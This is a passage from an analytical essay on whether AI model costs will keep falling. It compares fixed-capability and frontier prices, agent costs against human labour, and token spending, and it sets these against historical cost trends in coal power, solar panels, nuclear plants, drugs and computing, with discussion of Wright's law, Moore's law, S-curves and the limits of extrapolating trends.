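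A comparison of two models at one score can't establish a general rate, but it fits the lower end of Denain's overall estimate that costs fall five- to tenfold per year. He imagines that when an AI can first copy the web interface of a complex economic model, the job costs $50,000. Two years later, the same job would cost $500 if costs fell tenfold a year, or $2,000 if they fell fivefold.

Denain gives reasons why the fall in costs might slow. Very small models may never be capable agents, however well their developers train them. Models distilled from larger ones also seem to be more brittle, and they do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so costs measured on benchmarks may fall faster than the cost of useful work.

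He also doubts the 10,000-fold figure because it comes from a few points on charts without numbers on the horizontal axis. Ord partly answers this with another version of the o1 chart, which marks relative amounts of computing. But the charts cover only early reasoning models on one kind of mathematics problem. Denain points out that better training algorithms can make reinforcement learning improve models faster. In one study, a newer algorithm improved scores more than twice as steeply as an older one, though the study used much less computing than o1 or o3 did.

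Some of the evidence on Ord's side also supports Denain. Ord reports that o3 could match o1's results with about a third of the tokens, and that GPT-5 could match o3's with about a third of the tokens o3 used. Each generation therefore made existing abilities cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on the mock AIME rose almost as fast when cost was held constant as when it was not, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that most gains come from longer answers.

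Still, the two positions are largely compatible. Ord is concerned with what an ability costs when it first appears, and Denain with what happens to that cost afterwards. They disagree more about how long buyers will have to wait. Suppose AI can first do a job at *k* times the price a buyer is willing to pay, and that the price then falls by a factor of *r* each year. The wait is:

years = log(*k*) ÷ log(*r*)

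If a new ability first sells for ten times what buyers will pay, they wait one year if prices fall tenfold a year, or about 17 months if prices fall fivefold a year. If every new ability starts out ten times too expensive, affordable AI stays the same length of time behind the best AI and improves at the same pace. But if each new ability starts out further above what buyers will pay than the last one did, the wait gets longer and affordable AI improves more slowly than the record scores suggest.

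Ord's evidence is about *k*, the starting price relative to what buyers will pay, while Denain's is about *r*, how fast the price falls. A rapid fall shortens every wait, but it doesn't show whether the waits are getting longer.

### The cost of AI compared with human labour

How much buyers will pay usually depends on the alternative, which is often hiring a person. Denain credits this point to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. If a new model does ten-hour jobs instead of one-hour jobs, it can cost ten times as much per job and still be no more expensive relative to a person.

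How an AI agent's cost compares with a person's depends heavily on which person the buyer would hire. In an experiment in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix software problems as the code's maintainers. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. At $120 an hour, the fix would cost $10 from the maintainer and $162 from the contractor. An agent that did the job for $40 would be much cheaper than the contractor but four times as expensive as the maintainer.

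METR's researchers found that the success rates of AI agents matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times. An hourly cost based on METR's time horizons therefore makes AI look cheaper than it would to a company whose staff know the code well. Someone also has to check the work, and maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to grade each AI attempt, which would add $7 at the same wage.

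METR (2026) has since compared agents with people more directly by measuring an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and the agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. From interviews with two leading contributors, it estimated that each 1% gain in speed takes about 16 hours of human work, which costs roughly $2,500.

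METR then ran agents on the same problem, at around $10,000 a run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, and the highest expenditure horizon was $3,300. METR estimates that people would have charged about $3,750 for a 1.5% gain. So the best agents were good value for the first few thousand dollars, but then found little more to improve.

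On this problem, newer models were better value relative to people than older ones, which counts against a steady rise in relative costs. But this is only one problem, and METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its agents ran them inefficiently, but doubts that cheaper experiments would change the expenditure horizons much. The Decoder notes that the test left out newer models such as Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. METR also tested agents working alone, whereas many researchers would use AI as an assistant.

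### Why total bills can keep rising

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that coal consumption had soared after the Watt steam engine reduced the amount of coal needed for a given job. This became known as the Jevons paradox. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, sees the same pattern in AI, according to *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026).

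Total spending rises when use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. Analysts at the consulting firm Bain found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025, while token use rose to 5.5 times its earlier level. Together, these changes would make spending 2.75 times as high.

People buy more of most things when the price falls, so it isn't a paradox that customers use more tokens when tokens get cheaper. Jevons' observation was surprising because total use of coal rose even though each job needed less of it. In AI, the closest equivalent to coal is the total computing power or money that goes into producing tokens. Lower prices are also only one reason token use has grown. Bain's analysts say companies feel compelled to upgrade to newer models and agents now use more tokens per request.

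Some companies have struggled to control these costs. Rogelberg reports that Uber used up its annual AI budget in the first four months of 2026 and later limited monthly spending to $1,500 per employee.

By late summer, falling prices were largely offsetting growing use. UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September* cites data from the expense-tracking company Ramp: firms' spending on tokens rose 42% in July but only 1.5% over the next two months, even though usage kept growing. Inc. Russia reports that the average price in Ramp's data fell from a peak of $1.15 per million tokens in March to 68 cents by 9 September.

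Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that AI spending rose 1.65% in October to a new high, while the price per million tokens fell another 21% in a month. If both figures cover the same purchases, firms used about 29% more tokens for almost the same money.

The heaviest users strongly affect these totals, because 1% of the firms account for about 80% of the spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* puts typical monthly spending in that group at $9,873 per employee in July and $9,568 in September. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Phillips in November that the firms using AI the most were also slowing their spending the most.

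The October figures don't fit that description well. Typical spending in the top 1% rose 9%, to about $10,200 per employee, while in the top 10% it stayed roughly flat at $801. Ramp cautions that its estimate for the top 1% is volatile, and it has revised the earlier figures. From July to October, the heaviest users' spending was roughly level, with a dip in August.

Kharazian attributes the slowdown to lower prices and tighter cost control, not to weaker demand. Firms have set spending limits for employees and moved some requests to cheaper models. Inc. Russia reports that customers increasingly choose mid-range models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet, over the most expensive ones. This could make it harder for developers to pay for new frontier models, because employees of AI developers have said that a new model earns back much of its training cost in its first weeks on sale.

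## Do technologies in general get cheaper and better?

Transistors, solar panels and beer have all become cheaper to make over the decades, and people who call AI's improvement inevitable often treat it as another case of a general law. Researchers have tested several formulas for this law on historical prices, and the formulas forecast the prices of many products fairly well. But the costs of building nuclear plants and developing new drugs have risen for decades, and coal power stopped getting cheaper after most of a century of falling costs.

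### Wright's law

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright published a study of what aeroplanes cost to build. He explained that each plane took less labour as workers gained experience and got better tools. Researchers have since applied his idea to many other products, usually in this form:

cost of one unit = B × (cumulative production)^(−w)

Cumulative production is the number of units made so far, and B and w are constants that researchers fit for each product. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives a typical w of about 0.32, so each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by about 20%. If the 100th unit costs $1,000, the 200th costs $800 and the 400th costs $640. A tenfold fall in cost takes just over ten doublings, or about 1,300 times the cumulative production. A doubling can take only months for a new product but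 may take decades for an old one.

*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright studied only the manufacture of a fixed design and left out improvements that come from new designs. The cost of the Ford Model T followed Wright's law quite well for about two decades, according to McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*. Ford then brought out other models that performed better and cost more, so a forecast based on the Model T would have been too low for them. In AI, likewise, Wright's law could at best describe the fixed-capability price, and it does not cover the frontier price.

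### How the formulas did on past data

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compares six formulas for forecasting the prices of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. Each price record covered between 10 and 39 years. The researchers tested the formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data up to some past year, forecasting the later years and comparing the forecasts with what happened. They scored 37,745 forecasts this way.

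| Formula | What the cost depends on | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production up to the year before | About as well as Wright |
| Moore, generalised | Time alone | Nearly as well, slightly worse at long range |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse at short range |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual and cumulative production | Worse at long range |
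| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | So poorly that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison |

Under the generalised form of Moore's law, a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year, whatever anyone does. Nagy and colleagues describe this as the view that progress is "inexorable", which makes it the closest of the six laws to the claim that AI must improve. Under Wright's law, by contrast, progress depends on continued production.

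Wright's law forecast slightly more accurately than Moore's law, but its advantage at long range was on the borderline of statistical significance. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between formulas, so a forecaster gains much more from knowing which technology is involved than from choosing the right formula. A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one formula made a large error, the other usually made a similar error in the same direction.

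### Time or production?

The two formulas agree so closely because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by about 11% a year, and an observer can't tell whether time or growing output caused the fall. In general, if cumulative production grows as *e*^(*gt*) and the cost falls as *e*^(−*mt*), where *t* is time in years, then Wright's law holds with w = *m* ÷ *g*. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost all their cases, and that the fitted values of w were close to *m* ÷ *g*.

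The two laws give different forecasts only when the growth rate of production changes. If the doubling time in the example lengthened from two years to eight, Wright's law would predict that after eight years the product costs 80% of what it did, while Moore's law would predict 41%. Nagy and colleagues say that their database doesn't contain enough such cases to decide between the two. Moore's law has forecast costs well, but this doesn't show that the passage of time is enough to lower them, because production was also growing in nearly all of the data.

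Lower costs can also cause higher production. If a laboratory finds a cheaper way to make something, the price drops and people buy more of it. A chart of cost against cumulative production would then slope downwards even if nobody had learned anything from producing it. A chart of AI prices against the number of tokens sold would be ambiguous in the same way, since customers use more tokens when tokens get cheaper. Nordhaus's formula is meant to separate the effect of time from the effect of production. It fitted past data well but then forecast badly, as one would expect when time and production have risen together.

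### Which technologies get into the data

Nagy and colleagues included every suitable record they could find. Each record had to measure the same kind of unit throughout and give both cost and production for at least ten years without a gap, so a product that failed after three years couldn't qualify. Products in decline were also scarce, and annual production rarely fell much in any of the 62 cases. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* has a similar bias, because Christopher Benson and Christopher Magee looked for long series of performance data on as many technologies as they could find.

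Nagy and colleagues argue that using many datasets helps make any biases random. That helps with measurement errors, which differ from product to product, but adding more successful products doesn't make up for missing failures. The missing failures matter little for choosing between formulas, because all of them were tested on the same products, but they matter a lot for estimating how likely a new technology is to get cheaper. The rules do let in some technologies whose costs rose, because those technologies stayed in use long enough to leave a good record.

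### Solar panels

Solar modules, the panels that turn sunlight into electricity, have fallen in price by about 99% over four decades. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) uses an equation for the cost of a module to calculate how much changes in each term contributed to the decline. It then examines possible causes of those changes, such as research, larger factories and experience on the production line.

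MIT News reports that the main device-level cause of the fall in cost was higher conversion efficiency, the share of sunlight that a panel turns into electricity. A $100 panel that produces 100 watts costs $1 per watt. If better cells raise its output to 200 watts and the panel still costs $100, the cost falls to 50 cents per watt.

Research and development by governments and companies contributed most to these changes over the whole period. After 2001, economies of scale became almost as important. Government policies that enlarged the market were key because they gave companies a reason to do research and build bigger factories. Learning by doing, the usual explanation for Wright's law, accounted for less of the policies' effect.

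A smooth cost curve can therefore hide a change in what is driving costs down. Solar modules kept getting cheaper partly because economies of scale began to contribute more, and those depended on demand that governments had helped create. The decline was also interrupted in 2005 and 2006, when the price of silicon rose and solar cells became more expensive.

### Coal power

McNerney, Farmer and Trancik reconstructed the cost of generating electricity from coal in the United States back to 1882. They added up three parts:

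cost per kilowatt-hour = running costs + (coal + transport) ÷ (energy in the coal × efficiency) + yearly payments for the plant ÷ electricity it generates in a year

Between 1902 and 1970 the total fell by 90%, from about 30 cents to 3 cents in 2006 money. It then rose by 57% by 2006. The table gives the contribution of each cause in cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Cause | 1902–1970 | 1970–2006 |
|---|---|---|
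| Thermal efficiency | −15.0 | 0.0 |
| Fuller use of each plant | −7.0 | −0.1 |
| Construction cost | −3.4 | +1.5 |
| Operation and maintenance | −2.9 | +0.2 |
| Price of coal at the mine | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Transport, energy content and interest rates | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Total | −27.2 | +1.8 |

More than half of the long fall came from gains in efficiency, the share of the coal's energy that becomes electricity. The earliest plants had an efficiency of less than 3%, while the average plant of the 1960s managed about a third. American plants then stayed at 32% to 34% for the next half century. McNerney and colleagues calculate that raising efficiency from 33% to 43% would cut fuel costs by 23%. Another tenfold gain is physically impossible because efficiency can't exceed 100%.

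Construction costs caused most of the later rise. The cost of building a plant doubled between 1970 and 1987, partly because new laws required equipment to clean the exhaust gases. Scrubbers, which remove sulphur, add about 15% to the cost of a plant. Construction also took longer and new plants got smaller, but much of the increase remains unexplained. The later plants polluted less, so some of the extra money paid for an improvement that the price per kilowatt-hour doesn't measure.

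Fuel also limited how far the cost of electricity could fall. Over about 130 years, the price of coal moved up and down without any lasting trend. McNerney and colleagues think this is normal for a commodity. If everyone knew that coal would be far cheaper next year, traders would sell it now and the price would drop at once, so a long, predictable decline can't easily last. Between 1968 and 1978, rising coal prices alone raised the cost of electricity by 64%, though coal had become cheaper again by 2006. Even if plants started to get cheaper again, fuel would make up a growing share of the cost of electricity, and its price would become what the researchers call a "fluctuating floor".

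The 90% fall before 1970 happened even though the price of coal was flat, because plants kept using less coal per unit of electricity. The coal price became a floor only when efficiency stopped rising.

### Nuclear plants and new drugs

Unlike solar power, nuclear power has not become cheaper. Farmer and Lafond (2015) found in *How predictable is technological progress?* that costs fall exponentially in many technologies, but that nuclear costs have tended to rise worldwide. Arnulf Grubler reported in 2010 that construction costs had risen even in France, which built a long series of similar reactors under central direction and so had conditions for learning by doing as good as any country's.

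Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that later US nuclear plants of a given design had cost more than the first one, the reverse of Wright's law. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules account for only part of that increase.

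Drug development has an even worse record. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, after adjusting for inflation. One of their explanations is that a new drug has to improve on existing drugs, many of which are good and cheap. They also blame more cautious regulators and too much faith in brute-force screening of chemicals, but they didn't measure how much each cause contributed.

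The first explanation resembles the split between the two prices of AI. Medicines become cheap once their patents expire, but the next generation of medicines costs more to find. Patients benefit from the cheaper old medicines even though companies struggle with the rising cost of finding new ones.

DNA sequencing became far cheaper in the last decade of Scannell's data, yet the cost of an approved drug kept rising, because sequencing is only one step in developing a drug and trials on patients still take years. Cheaper tokens could likewise barely reduce the cost of a finished piece of work, if most of that cost comes from checking it or waiting for approval.

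### Why links between parts slow improvement

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues offer a theory of why some technologies improve faster than others. In their model, a technology is a set of parts, each with its own cost. Changing one part affects others that depend on it, as a new engine may require a new gearbox. At each attempt to improve the technology, an engineer picks a part at random and draws new costs for that part and all the parts it affects. If the new costs add up to less than the old ones, the engineer keeps the change.

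Improvement slows down even for a single part with no links to other parts. Suppose each attempt to improve the part gives it a random cost between 0 and 1. Half of all attempts will improve on a cost of 0.5, but only one in a hundred will improve on a cost of 0.01. A successful attempt halves the cost on average, but each halving takes about twice as many attempts as the one before. Cost therefore falls as a power law in the number of attempts, the same shape as Wright's law.

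Links make success much rarer. For one part that costs 0.1, an attempt succeeds 10% of the time. For a group of three parts that cost 0.3 together, all three new costs have to add up to less than 0.3, and the chance of that is 0.3³ ÷ 6, or less than half of 1%. If every part affects *d* parts, counting itself, the cost in the long run follows

cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γ*d*))

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part. The table takes γ as 1.

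| Parts affected by each change (*d*) | Fall in cost with each doubling of attempts | Attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times as many |
| 3 | 21% | 8 times as many |
| 10 | 7% | about 1,000 times as many |

The number of parts in a technology does not affect how fast it improves in the long run. A machine with a thousand independent parts can improve faster than one with twenty that all depend on one another. When some parts have more links than others, the slowest-improving part eventually makes up most of the cost and limits how fast the whole technology improves. If there is one such bottleneck, the cost stays level for long periods and then drops suddenly, whereas it falls more smoothly if several parts are equally slow to improve.

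The theory fits the contrast between a solar module and a nuclear plant, where changing one system can force changes to many others. But McNerney and colleagues propose tests of the model without carrying them out, and they acknowledge that γ is difficult to measure on its own. The model also assumes that engineers search at random, which real engineers don't do. Because its engineers reject any change that raises the cost, the model can explain slow progress but never a cost increase. Explaining why nuclear and coal plants became more expensive requires another factor, such as stricter requirements, more expensive inputs or less productive builders.

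### Which of these does AI resemble?

The software that runs AI models shares many features with technologies that improve quickly. Engineers can rewrite a kernel, swap the draft model or store the weights in fewer bits without changing most of the system. They can try an idea in hours, while nuclear engineers may wait ten years to see how a new design turns out. Once a method works, other companies can copy it without building a factory.

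The parts inside a model are less independent. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, improvements to a transformer helped much less in combination than their separate effects had suggested. A change to the network's basic design also usually requires retraining, so trying one on a frontier model is expensive.

The hardware looks more like the energy industry. Data centres are large construction projects that need land, permits and a great deal of electricity. The chips are mass-produced, as solar modules are, but they can run short. According to the newsletter *Is Compute the New Oil?*, Amazon raised the price of one of its services from $5.19 to $5.97 per hour for each H100 chip between August and October 2026. The price rose even though the H100 first shipped in 2022 and older chips normally get cheaper.

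Scarce chips affect the price of AI much as coal affected the price of electricity. Rents would start to set a floor under that price only if engineers stopped finding ways to use less chip time. The fast features therefore matter most for existing abilities, which engineers can keep making cheaper with better software. New frontier models depend more on the slow features, because developers have usually had to train them with more computing power than earlier models.

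### AI against earlier technologies

Roodman and Bye compare AI with four technologies whose prices fell a long way, and find that AI's price has fallen fastest by a wide margin. The yearly factors in the table come from Pplware's account of the full report, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Technology | Period | Yearly fall in price | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity, United States | 1892–1973 | 1.05-fold | 47 years |
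| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991–2024 | 1.16-fold | 16 years |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 1.51-fold | 5.6 years |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2025 | 1.84-fold | 3.8 years |
| AI at a fixed benchmark score | since 2023 | 13-fold | 11 months |

Roodman and Bye compare logarithms when they say AI is getting cheaper four times as fast as DNA sequencing did. AI gets 13 times cheaper in a year, which took sequencing a little over four years.

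The AI figure averages three years of measurements, while the others average between 24 and 81 years and include slow stretches as well as fast ones. A fairer comparison would use the best three years of each of the other technologies. That may not change the ranking, because the cost of achieving a given score is still falling almost fivefold a year even two years after a model first reaches it.

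The prices also measure different things, which matters more. Pplware reports that the researchers themselves see this mismatch. The AI figure covers a changing mix of services, while the other series follow the market prices of products that are probably more uniform. Zhu's index for the whole AI market fell by about 40% a year, slightly faster than the price of computing (34%) and slightly more slowly than that of DNA sequencing (46%). That index probably understates AI's progress, but AI's lead over every other technology clearly depends on how one measures its price.

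The end dates also make the record of one older technology, electricity, look better than it was. Its series stops in 1973, as Tom's Hardware notes, so it misses most of the rise in the cost of coal power between 1970 and 1985. Anyone who extended the trend from 1973 would have forecast cheaper electricity just as generating it was becoming more expensive.

Roodman and Bye chose technologies that transformed the economy, which makes sense for finding out whether anything has ever got cheaper as fast as AI. But their list is a poor guide to how often technologies keep getting cheaper, because it leaves out nuclear plants, new drugs and every invention that never became cheap enough to catch on.

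## Is a past trend a reason to expect more of the same?

A price that has fallen for years will often fall for another year, and a forecaster can correctly predict this without knowing why. But anyone who expected the speed of human travel to keep rising after 1969 as it had before would have been badly wrong. A trend deserves more weight when it has lasted a long time compared with how far ahead the forecast looks, and when the conditions that produced it still hold.

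### The case for trusting a trend

In the 1950s even the most optimistic space enthusiasts expected no Moon landing before 2000, according to Kevin Kelly's blog The Technium. A curve that extended past gains in vehicle speed correctly pointed to a much earlier date. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, in line with the curve, and American astronauts reached the Moon 12 years later. Someone who trusted the curve didn't need to know about the secret Soviet programme or which rocket designs would work.

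Experts may forecast less accurately than someone who simply extends the past trend, because they can see the obstacles ahead but not the solutions that nobody has found yet. The past rate of progress already includes the effect of unexpected solutions. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, made this kind of mistake about AI companies' revenue, and extending the trend would have given a better forecast. In 2023 he reasonably expected growth to slow as the companies got bigger, since large companies usually grow more slowly than small ones, and thought the leading ones might need ten years to reach $30 billion to $100 billion a year. About a year and a half later, he said on an Epoch AI podcast that growth had slowed less than he expected and that he had been too pessimistic.

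The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of what a record is worth on its own. If a trend has held for *n* years, the chance that it holds for *m* more is

(*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

The rule assumes that the trend has the same unknown chance of surviving each year, and that all possible values of that chance were equally likely at the start. The table applies the rule to a three-year record, about as long as Epoch AI's measurements of AI prices, and a 60-year record, about as long as that of Moore's law.

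| Record so far | One more year | Three more years | Ten more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 80% | 57% | 29% |
| 60 years | 98% | 95% | 86% |

On this basis alone, AI prices will probably keep falling for another year, but probably not at the same pace for another ten. Even these odds are somewhat too high, because people tend to notice and study the trends that have lasted.

The rule also counts an easy year the same as a year in which the trend survived a serious threat. A trend that has continued despite many predictions that it would end therefore deserves more weight than the table gives it, if those predictions were based on real obstacles, such as a physical limit, rather than vague pessimism.

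The speed curve also shows that a strong trend can end abruptly. The crew of Apollo 10 reached nearly 40,000 kilometres an hour in 1969, and nobody travelled faster in the following fifty years. Faster travel was physically possible, but the American government cut its spending on space after winning the race to the Moon.

### Trends and laws

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that people who predict the course of history confuse trends with laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought watching trends such as technical progress had encouraged this mistake.

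A scientific law describes what happens whenever certain conditions are met. In an example from Popper, quoted on the website Farnam Street, any thread of a certain kind breaks if it carries more than one pound. To predict that a particular thread of this kind will break, one also has to know that somebody has hung, say, two pounds on it. But a trend is a fact about one place and period, such as the 90% fall in the cost of American coal power between 1902 and 1970, and it can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change.

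Astronomers can predict eclipses far in advance without attaching any conditions, and Popper thought this had misled people about what science can do. Eclipses are predictable because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, while human societies are none of these.

A forecast about AI can follow the same pattern as the thread. If chips deliver 30% more performance per dollar and nothing else changes, the computing for a job costs 23% less. Forecasting that drop for next year requires evidence that chips will improve by that much.

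Popper accepted that some trends have explanations and last as long as certain conditions do, but those conditions may themselves be trends. The price of AI falls partly because chips improve, and chips improve partly because companies spend more on developing them. A forecaster who has explained one trend may therefore still be relying on another. Jordan (1963) points out in *Philosophy and Ideology* that no one can be sure of having found all the conditions. So even a trend with a good explanation may end unexpectedly.

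Given this distinction, AI's past improvement doesn't prove that it must keep improving, but neither does the distinction show that AI will probably stop. Popper thought trends were useful in practice, and a trend can last for decades without anyone understanding it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Hudelson's objection that Popper failed to show that there can be no laws of social development. Wright's law might be such a law, but it makes lower costs depend on more production, so it wouldn't guarantee that costs fall even if it held everywhere.

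Popper also argued that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge. If he is right, nobody can be certain whether a new method will arrive when an old one stops working.

### Exponentials and S-curves

Growth that looks exponential may be the early part of an S-curve, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, and finally levels off near a limit. One common formula for such a curve is

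y = L ÷ (1 + (L − 1) × 2^(−t))

where L is the limit and t is the time in years. The quantity y starts at 1 and at first almost doubles every year. The table compares two S-curves with an exponential that doubles every year for ever.

| Year | No limit | Limit of 1,000 | Limit of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 128 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
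| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |

For the first five years the three curves differ by no more than about 3%, far less than the uncertainty in most measurements of AI. By year 10 the lower S-curve is only half as high as the exponential, but the higher one still looks exponential. All three curves could fit five years of data about equally well, yet their forecasts for year 15 would differ more than thirtyfold.

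Evidence about a trend's limit has to come from outside the trend. Physics limits the efficiency of a power plant, for example, and a model stored with 4 bits per number has little precision left to lose. Some limits come from the measurement rather than the technology. A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so it levels off even if the models keep improving.

### Does a new method always take over?

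In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve. He argues that when one method approaches its limit, another takes over, so a series of S-curves adds up to continuing exponential growth. He thinks the growth also speeds up, because engineers use each generation of tools to build a better one. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he claims that this makes the "Singularity", a point at which the rate of progress rises towards infinity, inevitable.

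Kurzweil's main evidence is the speed per $1,000 of 49 well-known calculators and computers. Over the twentieth century, engineers moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits, and computing power per dollar grew faster over the course of these four changes. By his account, it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

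He supports the argument with a mathematical model, whose core is two assumptions:

computing power per dollar = *a* × knowledge

yearly gain in knowledge = *b* × computing power per dollar

Together they make knowledge grow by a constant percentage, because the more people know, the faster they learn. But the model leaves out the possibility that discoveries get harder. Suppose *a* and *b* both equal 1 and knowledge starts at 1. After ten years of continuous growth, it reaches about 22,000. If the yearly gain instead rises only with the square root of computing power, knowledge reaches 36. So exponential growth depends on an assumption about research that the model doesn't test.

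To make the growth accelerate, Kurzweil adds the assumption that spending on computing also grows exponentially. His law is therefore more conditional than it sounds. If investors stop increasing their spending, the model no longer gives accelerating growth.

The record since 2001 counts against the acceleration. Kurzweil's formula, fitted to twentieth-century data, implies that computing power per dollar should be growing about 2.2-fold a year by 2026. Robi Rahman estimates growth of 1.3-fold a year for AI chips, which is also slower than the average of 1.51-fold that Roodman and Bye give for computing from 1940 to 2001. The comparison is loose, because Rahman's figure may miss some of the gain from calculating with shorter numbers. Even so, computing seems to have kept getting cheaper, but not at an accelerating rate.

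Four replacements out of four is a good record, but computing is famous partly because its engineers kept finding replacements. Gains in efficiency made American coal power cheaper until the 1960s, and engineers found no comparable successor to them. The argument is more convincing when a successor already exists, but even then it may not take over. In 2001 Kurzweil could point to nanotube circuits that worked in laboratories and to research on optical, DNA and quantum computing. None of these has displaced the silicon chip, although manufacturers now build some chips in layers.

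### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. Moore's law outlasted many predictions of its end, partly because its definition changed. The historian Cyrus Mody writes in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* that people have continually reformulated the law to keep it accurate. Mollick (2006) also questioned its reputation for accuracy.

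One of the conditions behind it did fail. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM had shown in 1974 why smaller transistors didn't make chips overheat. The power a transistor uses while switching is roughly

power ∝ capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

where capacitance measures how much charge the transistor stores at a given voltage. Suppose engineers make a transistor 0.7 times as long and wide. Twice as many then fit on the same chip. Capacitance and voltage both fall to 0.7 of their old values, and the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. Each transistor uses 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half as much power, so the chip has twice as many transistors, all of them faster, and gives off no more heat.

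In the mid-2000s, engineers could no longer keep reducing the voltage as transistors shrank, because at very low voltages transistors leak current even when they are switched off. If the voltage stays the same, each smaller transistor uses about 0.7 times as much energy per switch but switches 1.4 times as often, so it uses about as much power as the old one. Putting twice as many on a chip then doubles the heat. Clock speeds, which had risen for decades, levelled off at a few billion cycles a second.

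Engineers responded by putting more than one processor on each chip, using new insulating materials to reduce leakage, and later giving transistors a raised fin that makes them easier to switch off fully. They also moved suitable work to GPUs, which do many simple calculations at once. The number of transistors per chip kept rising, but ordinary programs no longer ran much faster on each new chip unless programmers could divide the work among several processors. Extrapolating from past trends would therefore have predicted transistor counts correctly but overestimated how fast existing software would run.

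The fixes arrived in time partly because the industry had planned for them. Making a chip takes many interdependent steps, and a company that changes one needs other companies to change theirs, often years in advance. According to IEEE Spectrum, an industry-wide plan called the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors turned Moore's law into targets that everyone could work towards. Moore said the law had become something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry", as van Gerven reports in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*. Kelly disagrees, arguing that the trend is inherent in the materials and that people can do little to change its pace.

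The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, argues that technological trends persist partly because engineers believe they will. His main example is the supercomputer. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in the field generally agreed on how fast speeds would rise, for example tenfold every five years. The designer of the ETA10 supercomputer told MacKenzie that he had therefore aimed for ten times the speed of its predecessor before choosing how to achieve it. A chip expert expected new components to provide a fourfold gain, so the designer used several processors at once to get the remaining factor of 2.5.

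When one source of improvement falls short of the target, engineers look for another to make up the difference. They may also avoid aiming much higher than the target, because that risks an expensive failure. MacKenzie doesn't think belief in a prediction is enough to make it come true, because many predictions fail and the physical world limits what engineers can do.

When people are working to maintain a trend, it can continue even if any one technique fails. A loss of confidence is a greater threat, because a company that no longer expects its rivals to improve has less reason to pay for the next advance. The same may be true of AI, where developers build enormous data centres because they expect revenue from better models to cover the cost.

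Maintaining Moore's law has also become much more expensive. Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat the growth rate of a technology as the product of two things:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to the American Economic Association's summary, chip density grew steadily by 35% a year in log terms, which means it doubled every two years, while research productivity fell by 6.8% a year. At that rate, research effort had to double roughly every ten years to keep the growth rate constant. With a constant number of researchers, the growth rate would have halved about every ten years.

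Believers in the trend can fairly reply that the industry found 18 times as many researchers in the past because better chips were worth paying for. But the research workforce can't keep growing faster than the population forever, and a chart of transistor counts didn't show the rising cost of research. The need for more researchers also undermines Kurzweil's model, in which research never gets harder.

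### Do many causes make a trend safer?

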